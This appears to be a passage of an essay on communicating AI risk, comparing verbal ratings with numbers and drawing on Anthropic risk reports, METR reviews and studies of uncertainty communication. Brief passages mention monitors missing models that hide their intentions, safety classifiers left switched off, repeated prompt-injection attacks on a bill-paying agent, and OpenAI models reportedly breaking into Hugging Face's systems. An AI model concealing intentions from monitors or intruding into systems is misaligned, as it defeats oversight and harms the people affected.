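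Anthropic had already used better wording, which made the limits of its evidence clear. In February it rated the threat from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, when discussing Model 2, it also said it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

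A single rating can also hide severity. Mowshowitz notes that the August report treats risk as total expected harm, which combines how likely each harm is with how bad it would be. On that measure, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth counts the same as a certainty of killing 800. Most governments would respond very differently to these two dangers.

The word "low" also hid a disagreement. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to review a draft of the report. The Next Web reports that, according to the model's review, senior people had argued for and against raising the rating, and the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic could have published the range of these people's estimates.

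### Ratings and the evidence behind them

A rating can be right even when the published evidence for it is poor. In May 2026, METR reviewed another of Anthropic's February ratings, which put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low". Anthropic had supported the rating partly with a survey of how its staff used Claude. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself.

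METR would probably have rejected the rating if it had seen only the report. It accepted "very low" because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A careful reader could therefore reasonably have distrusted the rating in February, even though it was probably correct.

In another case, Anthropic was mistaken about its own safeguards. Its February table rated the risk of known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed among the protections classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous answers. But The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms through which contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant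 for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

Anthropic later used a Claude model to screen the contractors' side of these exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger to the public, but also concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely. In August it corrected its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

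Few companies publish a correction of this kind, and Anthropic deserves credit for it. But nobody could have found the mistake in the February rating from the words "very low" alone. The rating would have been more useful if the company had stated the assumption behind it, such as "This rating assumes that the classifiers run on all outside traffic." An engineer who knew about the contractor platforms could then have seen that the assumption was false.

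In November, METR reviewed the August report and objected to how it presented a number. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace would take one year. In the public version of the report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

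"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.2, and readers of the public version could not tell which was closer to the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and it concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. The estimate was so uncertain that it hardly mattered which side of the threshold its midpoint fell on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

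### How "low" and "more than 10 per cent" can both be true

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported this figure after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Readers might naturally suspect that either Hubinger or the company is not telling the truth.

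But the two statements concern different dangers. Anthropic's August rating covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, including any harm they might do by corrupting later models. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, which might arise when AI systems help build ever more capable successors, and stressed that the risk from current models was still low. Hubinger's estimate also covers ten years and AI in general, not only Anthropic's.

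A risk that is low today can become high within a decade if it keeps growing. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and doubles every year, it reaches about 5 per cent in the tenth year, and the chance of extinction at some point in the ten years is about 10 per cent. Someone who believed these figures could honestly call the present risk low and also agree with Coxon that the companies are gambling with our lives.

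People who read only the company's rating will still get the wrong idea of what its experts believe. Mowshowitz would like future risk reports to also project the danger from future models. These projections would be much more speculative than a rating of present models, but readers could then see both.

Some of the doubts staff have expressed concern models that already exist, so a difference in time span doesn't explain them. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The report does not directly contradict the August rating, because the companies may have built the models after July, and a model can be too dangerous to release but fairly safe under close guard. The phrase "many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand. A staff survey with a published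 number of respondents would be better evidence, if it avoided the faults METR found in the earlier one.

### How people read probability words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an invasion of Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. They had agreed on the phrase, but their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

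The IPCC tries to prevent this by defining its terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent, and "very unlikely" means one below 10 per cent. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave American volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The volunteers' answers often differed from the IPCC's definitions, even when they could look those definitions up. They tended to choose figures too close to 50 per cent, reading "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as more likely.

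In a study published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and found much the same pattern everywhere. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself contained the numbers, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". A developer that keeps its verbal ratings should therefore print the range beside the word every time, since a glossary at the back probably wouldn't help much.

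European guidelines define a "common" side effect of a drug as one that occurs in 1 to 10 per cent of patients, and a "very rare" one as occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and Theo Raynor reported in 2002 that members of the public, on average, took "common" to mean about 45 per cent and "very rare" to mean about 4 per cent, which is 400 times the official maximum for "very rare".

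Two years later, the same researchers tested whether numbers work better, in a study of 120 heart patients. Patients who read that constipation was a "common" side effect of their medicine put their chance of getting it at 34 per cent on average, while those who read that it affected 2.5 per cent of patients put their chance at 8 per cent. For inflammation of the pancreas, the average was 18 per cent among those who read "rare" and 2 per cent among those who read the correct figure, 0.04 per cent. Patients given numbers still overestimated both risks, but by much less.

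The most awkward result for Anthropic comes from a survey of 1,003 adults in England that Rebecca Webster and colleagues published in 2017. Respondents estimated how many people in 10,000 would suffer a side effect, based on different leaflet wordings. Their answers fell into two groups, one for wordings that suggest a high risk and one for those that suggest a low risk. Within each group, adverbs such as "very" made almost no difference. If people read AI risk ratings the same way, most would not notice a change from "very low" to "low".

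Professional readers of risk reports may interpret these words better than the public does, and side effects are a more familiar danger than sabotage by an AI model. But Kent's colleagues were also professionals, and the IPCC and the drug regulators had at least defined their words. An event the IPCC would call "very unlikely" can be a thousand times as probable as a side effect a drug leaflet calls "very rare", and Anthropic's "very low" could mean either of these or something else.

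### Natural frequencies

Even accurate percentages can confuse people when a problem involves more than one of them. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 0.1 per cent of its runs, and that a monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous runs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged run was dangerous is about 8 per cent, but many people guess about 90 per cent.

The answer is easier to see in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within one group. Out of 10,000 runs, 10 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless runs. So 9 of the 109 flagged runs, or about 8 per cent, are dangerous. The counts already show that harmless runs are far more common, which a reader given percentages has to remember.

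Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 48 German doctors problems of this kind about medical tests. The doctors answered 10 per cent correctly when the problems used probabilities and 46 per cent when they used natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller improvement across many studies, from about 4 per cent correct to about 24. Most people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies, so a developer that publishes a monitor's accuracy should also work out the final figure for its readers.

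Another advantage of counts is that the writer has to say what is being counted. For the bill-paying agent, "a 1 per cent risk" could mean 1 per cent of attacks, customers or years, which are very different risks.

### One per cent of attacks and one in a million users

Suppose that 1 per cent of attacks on the agent succeed. A customer might take this to mean that the agent is 99 per cent safe, but a thief who fails once can try again. Each attack fails with probability 0.99, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

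1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

A thief whose attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At the 1.2 per cent success rate the company found in its own test, 100 attempts would give the thief about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that one customer in 100 has chosen settings that let every attack through, and that the other 99 are immune. The success rate across all customers is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen customer have only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding even once, because repeating the attack on the same customer never changes the result. A thief who learns from each failure, however, could do better than 63 per cent. It is therefore safer for the company to measure how often skilled attackers succeed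 within 100 attempts on the same account, and to publish that figure beside the rate for a single attempt.

A small risk can also become a large number of cases when many people share it. Suppose that an AI product gives each user a one in a million chance per year of some serious injury. For one user, this is a tiny risk. Among a billion users, it means:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 injuries a year

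That is almost three a day. If the injuries are independent of one another, the yearly total will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100, so the company can be practically certain that its product will injure hundreds of people. It can honestly tell any one user that they are very unlikely to be injured, but it can't honestly tell a regulator that injuries are unlikely.

Even if the injury were fatal, the risk to each person would be at the edge of what Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards as broadly acceptable, which is 1 in a million a year. That limit works reasonably well for a factory with 500 workers, where it would mean one death in 2,000 years. A company with a billion users should publish the expected number of cases as well as the risk to each person, because regulators need both figures, even though users need only the risk to each person.

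### False precision and honest ranges

The main objection to numbers is that they suggest knowledge nobody has. If Anthropic announced that the risk of sabotage was 1 in 4,300, the figure would come from combining several judgements, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten. Readers might instead assume it came from records like those insurers keep on car accidents. They would be more likely to recognise "very low" as a judgement.

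Numbers also tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in November was that the company was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Four days after METR published the estimate, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarised it as "CI ~1.3x-3x". CI stands for confidence interval, a statistical term that sounds much more exact than "would not be surprised".

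METR's work is nevertheless a good model of how to publish an uncertain number, because it gave ranges and explained where they came from. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that scores on an index combining many tests of a model's abilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

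Together, these figures show that the conclusion depends at least as much on choices in the analysis as on chance variation in the scores. The confidence interval alone would not have shown this, because it assumes that the chosen analysis is right. METR based its broader guess of 1.3 to 3 on all the evidence and presented it as a judgement.

Outsiders still can't check everything behind that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they would not have learned from the estimate alone.

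Numbers can make an uncertain estimate look too precise, but putting it in words leaves it just as uncertain and can hide large disagreements. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among forecasters with excellent records on other questions was 0.38 per cent. Both groups could have called the risk "low" and believed that they agreed. They might give different figures today, but because they gave numbers, readers can still see how far apart they were.

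There is also evidence that fairly fine distinctions between probabilities can be worth making. In a study published in 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of forecasts about world politics. Rounding the forecasts to the few categories that verbal scales provide made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. However, those forecasters had made many predictions and soon found out whether they were right. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so this result supports using numbers for the risk of theft or injury much more strongly than for the risk of human extinction.

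In 1990 Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found that most people would rather express a probability in words but receive it as a number. One reason for speakers to prefer words is that it makes them harder to prove wrong. That may be comfortable for a company, but its customers and regulators need to know when it has been wrong.

An honest estimate of a catastrophic risk may span a very wide range, perhaps from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. A developer may feel that publishing this range would make it look incompetent. But if a legislature's limit on the risk fell inside the range, legislators would see that nobody has shown that the models meet the limit. If the developer only called the risk "low", they might assume that the models do.

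The developer should also explain why the two ends of its range differ. It might write: "The lower figure assumes that our monitors would catch a model that was hiding its intentions, and the higher figure assumes that they would not. We have tested them on 400 cases of deliberate concealment, and they missed 31." An outside evaluator could then repeat the test with its own cases and tell the legislature which end of the range is more credible.

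## How people respond when uncertainty is admitted or denied

Admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust in the speaker only slightly, though much depends on the wording. Psychologists have tested this in dozens of experiments, mostly on subjects such as unemployment, climate change and vaccines. A developer that publishes a wide range for the risk from its models may fear that the public will trust it less than a competitor that calls its models safe. But admitting uncertainty may also make people less willing to do what the speaker wants, and a company may mind that more than a loss of trust.

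### Trust and trustworthiness

An audience gives trust, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or organisation being trusted. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls more trust in general "a stupid aim". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. O'Neill would rather see more trust in the trustworthy and none in anyone else, which requires people to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. A parent may trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. A customer might trust the company that sells the bill-paying agent to report its test results honestly, but not trust the agent with a savings account.

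A message can raise trust and still be bad. Suppose two companies sell bill-paying agents. One agent resists 999 attacks in 1,000 and the other resists 800. Both companies run the same reassuring advertisement, and trust in both agents rises by ten points. The second company's customers then expose more money to theft. A better message would raise trust in the first agent and lower it in the second, even if average trust stayed the same.

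Most of the experiments on admitted uncertainty measure average trust, so they can show how much trust a speaker loses by admitting it, but not whether the audience ended up trusting the right people.

O'Neill also suggests how an honest speaker can stand out. The shop where she buys her socks takes them back without asking questions. A shop that sold bad socks would lose money on that offer, so the offer is evidence that the socks are good. An advertisement calling the socks excellent is weaker evidence, because it costs the same whether or not they are.

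### Ranges and hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) used a series of online experiments to compare two ways of admitting that a figure is uncertain. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about one of three figures, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, which an official report put at 1,484,000. One group saw only the figure, another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

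On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 among people who saw it alone, 4.31 among those who saw the range and 3.51 among those who read the verbal hedge. The gap between the first two averages was small enough to be due to chance.

Across the four online experiments, which had 4,249 participants, a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and the hedge lowered it by 0.55. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the range will trust the figure less than a randomly chosen reader who saw only the figure about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the range had no effect. For the hedge, it is about 65 times in 100. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the figure, and the hedge had a small one (0.21 standard deviations).

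Saying that the unemployment figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" probably did more damage because it raised doubt without indicating how large the error could be. The figure was uncertain by less than 5 per cent either way, but someone who read only that phrase might have imagined 30 per cent. Words such as "very low" also leave readers guessing at the size.

Readers paid little attention to how wide a range was. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain they thought the figure was. In the third, a news text reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a wide range of 17,000 to 215,000. People who saw this range trusted the figure about as much as people who didn't. Trust did fall when the text gave the same uncertainty as "±99,000".

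By O'Neill's standard this is a failure, though a speaker may find it comforting, because readers had good reason to trust that figure less. A developer that publishes a wide range should therefore also explain what the range means for the reader's decision, for example by saying, "We cannot rule out that the risk is above the legal limit."

The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of an article, in which they read that unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, trust in the figure and in the statisticians was about the same for all three versions, although those who saw the range noticed more uncertainty.

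The BBC result supports using ranges outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that verbal hedges are harmless. The verbal version only added the word "estimated", which readers in the third online experiment had not taken as a sign of uncertainty. Survey respondents also considered the statisticians fairly trustworthy to begin with, rating them 5.28 out of 7.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same result for COVID-19 statistics in a larger experiment with 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in its source.

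These averages include people who react in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older American studies in which a government agency gave a range for an environmental health risk. Between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A developer that publishes ranges should expect some people to think worse of it for doing so.

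### Uncertainty that nobody can put a number on

In 2019 Howe, MacInnis and colleagues showed a national sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction that global warming would raise the oceans by about 4 feet over the next century. Some respondents also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), the full range increased the share of respondents who reported high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with the single estimate, though speakers can't always give a range.

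Half of the respondents also read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. With this addition, the share reporting high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than with the single estimate. Howe's summary, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, concludes that "too much uncertainty backfires".

That conclusion may be too strong, because Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, classify the combined message as having no significant effect. The safer conclusion is that the storm statement cancelled the benefit of the range. Respondents also learned from it about an extra danger, so they may have been reacting to worse news as well as to greater uncertainty.

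An AI developer often needs to make both kinds of statement. The company selling the bill-paying agent might say, "We expect between 150 and 250 thefts this year. A new kind of attack could make that figure much too low." The second sentence may undo the trust gained from the first, but customers need it because thieves do invent new attacks. The company could limit the doubt by adding a commitment, such as "If thefts pass 400, we will switch payments off." Howe and colleagues did not test such a commitment, so we can only guess whether it would restore trust.

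Gustafson and Rice tried to find out why experiments on uncertainty seem to contradict one another. They collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted them by the kind of uncertainty in the message. Their four kinds, with invented examples for the bill-paying agent, are:

- Technical uncertainty, which is a range or a probability: "Between 150 and 250 customers will lose money." The effects on belief and trust were positive or absent.
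- Deficient uncertainty, which is a known gap in knowledge: "Nobody has tested the agent on handwritten invoices." The effects were mixed.
- Consensus uncertainty, which is disagreement among experts or in the evidence: "Our engineers disagree about how many attacks will succeed." This accounted for most of the negative effects.
- Scientific uncertainty, which is the possibility that later research will overturn any finding: "This is our best estimate today, but it may change." Few experiments had tested it, and their results were mixed.

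This largely explains the results on unemployment and sea levels. The ranges in both sets of experiments expressed technical uncertainty, while the verbal hedge and the storm statement indicated gaps in knowledge.

Gustafson and Rice write in their review that no experiment found harm from technical uncertainty or a benefit from disagreement, but their table lists one exception to each. In a 1995 study of chemical hazards, numerical uncertainty made the source seem less expert. In a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's opinion of the state of scientific knowledge. Many of the reviewed experiments used small samples of students.

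Gustafson and Rice suggest that disagreement does the most harm because it is direct evidence against the claim. Someone who learns that three out of ten engineers expect many thefts has reason to think the reassuring majority may be wrong, so it is reasonable for them to lose some trust.

AI developers can hardly avoid this kind of uncertainty, since experts disagree widely about the risks from advanced AI. If Anthropic had published separate estimates from the staff who disagreed over its "low" rating, readers might have seen them as a range, which would probably have reduced their trust in the company only a little, or as a dispute, which might have reduced it more. In either case, publishing the estimates would have made Anthropic more trustworthy.

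Admitting that the evidence is poor can also lower trust. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* reports two randomised trials of how people respond to information about the evidence behind public health measures. In the first, people who read that the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19 was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than people who read that it was of high quality. This difference was appropriate, because weak evidence should persuade people less than strong evidence.

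### More trust, less uptake

Michael Bang Petersen and three colleagues at Aarhus University tested what happens when health authorities are open about a vaccine's drawbacks. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes their preregistered experiments (with plans published in advance) on more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. They found that this openness "decreases acceptance but increases trust", in the words of their 2021 paper's title. Vague reassurance did no better at persuading people to accept a vaccine, and it left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

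Kerr, Schneider and colleagues found a similar split between trust and persuasion in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). In the first of two experiments, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults read one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. One was adapted from the National Health Service's website and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The other gave figures for benefits and side effects and admitted that nobody knew how long immunity would last. On a seven-point scale, trust in the information averaged 5.28 for the first text and 5.39 for the second, a gap too small to mean much.

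In the second experiment, 1,034 people answered questions about a new nuclear power station. Readers trusted the balanced text more than one adapted from government arguments for building the station (4.92 versus 4.70, d = 0.17). But the one-sided text produced more support for the station, so a minister who chose between the texts by public support would pick the one readers trusted less.

In both experiments, the balanced text did best among people who already had doubts about vaccines or nuclear power. The strongest supporters of vaccines, about 14 per cent of the sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more. A company that tests its messages on its most enthusiastic customers may therefore wrongly conclude that openness does not help.

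Some evidence suggests that people who distrust official messages notice what is missing from them. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61 per cent of these felt that important information was missing. People are not always right about why they hold an opinion, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

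Companies face the same choice between uptake and trust. If an honest set-up screen leads 30 per cent of customers to leave the bill-paying agent switched off, a sales manager will see a loss, but some of those customers will have made the decision that suits them. The benefit to the company's reputation is harder to measure than the lost sales and may arrive years later.

### The attraction of zero risk

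Speakers are tempted to deny uncertainty partly because people value certainty highly. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked students to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent took the certain 3,000. But when students chose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent preferred the gamble for 4,000.

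These two majorities conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. If u is the value a person places on a sum of money, then preferring the certain 3,000 means that:

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Dividing both sides by four gives:

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

Someone who chooses the certain 3,000 should therefore also prefer the 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Many people don't, because going from 80 per cent to certainty matters more to them than going from 20 to 25 per cent, even though both steps multiply the chance of winning by 1.25. Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect.

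In 1987 Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber found a similar preference when they asked shoppers how much more they would pay for household products, such as an insecticide, that caused fewer injuries. Shoppers would pay more to cut injuries from 5 per 10,000 bottles to none than from 10 to 5, although both cuts prevent the same number.

The shoppers' preference for zero risk may have been reasonable, since a parent who knows that a product is harmless can stop locking it away. But the preference rewards companies that claim a small risk is zero. Suppose customers would pay 1 euro a year more for an agent with 1 theft a year per 10,000 customers instead of 5, and 5 euros more for one with none. A company that has reached 1 can earn an extra 4 euros per customer by claiming zero. With 100,000 customers, the false claim brings in 400,000 euros a year, and only about ten customers a year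 will discover that it is false.

Companies can also make a risk seem to vanish by describing it differently. In 1982 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people whether they would accept a vaccine that halved their risk of a disease. Forty per cent said yes. Others read that the disease had two equally common strains, and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one and none against the other. Fifty-seven per cent of them accepted it, although it reduced their total risk by the same amount.

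An AI company could make customers feel safer than they are by announcing that its agent is "completely immune to instructions hidden in PDF attachments", even if the claim is true. Such immunity is also less useful than a vaccine against only some strains of a virus, because attackers can switch to ordinary emails, whereas a virus does not choose its strain to suit the vaccine.

People also dislike risks of unknown size, and tend to prefer a 30 per cent chance of a gain to a chance somewhere between 20 and 40 per cent. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* acknowledges this aversion but says it does not justify silence, since studies also suggest that people want to be told about uncertainty.

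### Experiments on AI risk

No published randomized experiment appears to have compared trust in an AI company between people shown its admission of risk and people shown its reassurance. The closest recent work examines warnings about AI products.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, recruited 500 American adults for a study of health questions put to chatbots. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below sample conversations. The other 384 first went through cards that each named a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. On a five-point scale, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among those who saw the cards (d = 0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI risks in general.

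The cards made people warier. The researchers had also expected them to make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, but confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be chance. The survey did not measure how well people chose, though, and someone who had been relying on a chatbot too readily ought to feel less confident after learning about its faults.

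The drop in trust may have been good. In the comparison group, people with less understanding of chatbots trusted them more, and the cards narrowed this gap. But the experiment cannot establish whether the drop was good, because the researchers did not have professionals check the sample answers. It also measured trust in chatbots, not in whoever wrote the warning, so it does not show whether a developer would gain or lose trust by publishing such cards.

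*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) comes closer to O'Neill's question because its participants had to decide whether to rely on AI systems of varying quality. Without information about quality, they relied on AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure markedly improved their results by steering those who used AI away from the bad systems. This improvement is better evidence for disclosure than a rise in trust would be, because it shows people making better choices. Even with full disclosure, however, participants relied on AI less than they should have.

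*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes a script that urged people to worry about catastrophic risks because the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For a second round, the consultants replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the script became much more persuasive. The rounds took place weeks apart, while news of the incident was spreading, so the news may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that a specific incident persuades people who are unmoved by an executive's opinion.

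At a public event at Harvard University, people gave their estimates of existential risk from AI before and after a talk and discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and that estimates changed more among people who knew less about the subject. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the general public might respond differently.

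In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, blames the public's negative view of AI mainly on a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments rather than on warnings by AI leaders. He has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the experiments on uncertainty give it some support, since admitting uncertainty rarely did much damage to trust in the speaker.

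Those experiments apply only partly to AI developers. Most concerned official statisticians or scientists, whom participants trusted fairly well, but Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer* reports that in Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement. Low trust might make an admission of risk less believable, but it might also make openness more valuable, as it was among people who doubted vaccines or nuclear power.

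The size of the uncertainty differs too. The widest range in the unemployment experiments ran from 17,000 to 215,000, so the top was about 13 times the bottom. In a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 for a catastrophic AI risk, the top is 10,000 times the bottom. A range that wide means very little is known about the risk, so readers who accept the narrower range may well take the wider one as an admission that nobody knows anything.

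A statistics office also has nothing to sell. When a developer says its product could be catastrophic, some people will credit it for speaking against its own interest, and others will suspect it of boasting about the product's power. We can't tell from the experiments on unemployment which reaction would be more common.

Companies currently have little reason to find out how people would respond if they admitted AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies report these risks, found that most acknowledge none in public. It argues that companies that do acknowledge risks gain little credit and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them. If every company had to disclose its risks, an honest company would no longer look like the only one with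 problems.

### British beef

Experiments usually measure trust minutes after people have read a message. They cannot show how the public reacts when the truth about a danger comes out after years of denial. Evidence on that has to come from history, and the best-documented cases ended badly.

Disasters are a biased sample of official reassurances because they leave out the ones that proved right. After 1998, for example, British health officials insisted that the MMR vaccine did not cause autism. They were right, so no inquiry has examined their reassurances as a failure. Disasters such as the L'Aquila earthquake, which led to a trial of Italian scientists, therefore can't show how often reassurance goes wrong. But investigators with access to documents and witnesses can show how it does damage.

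Vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in Britain in 1986. In 1989 an expert group led by Richard Southwood told the government that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance far more than the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer said that everyone could eat beef safely.

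In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new human brain disease, which has since killed 178 people in the UK. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips found in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. The government had reassured the public to prevent an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry called this campaign a mistake. When the government reversed its position, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what it said about other risks.

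The belief that beef was safe also weakened the safeguards. From November 1989 the law required slaughterhouses to remove the brain, spinal cord and other cattle parts most likely to carry the infection. The government's claim that beef was safe depended on this work, but in 1995 inspectors found carcasses with pieces of spinal cord still attached. The inquiry concluded that people had applied the measures less rigorously because many did not believe BSE threatened human life. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard the chief medical officer call beef safe had little reason to think a few centimetres of spinal cord mattered.

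The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, which makes early warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Some slaughterhouses might have cut corners whatever the government said, because careful work takes longer. Even so, officials could have told the truth as they then understood it: "Beef is very unlikely to harm you if slaughterhouses remove the dangerous parts. We are checking that they do." The public would then have had a reason to ask for the results of the checks.

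### Japan's nuclear power stations

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The wave was more than twice as high as engineers had planned for. The station lost almost all its electricity, the cooling failed, and the cores of three reactors melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

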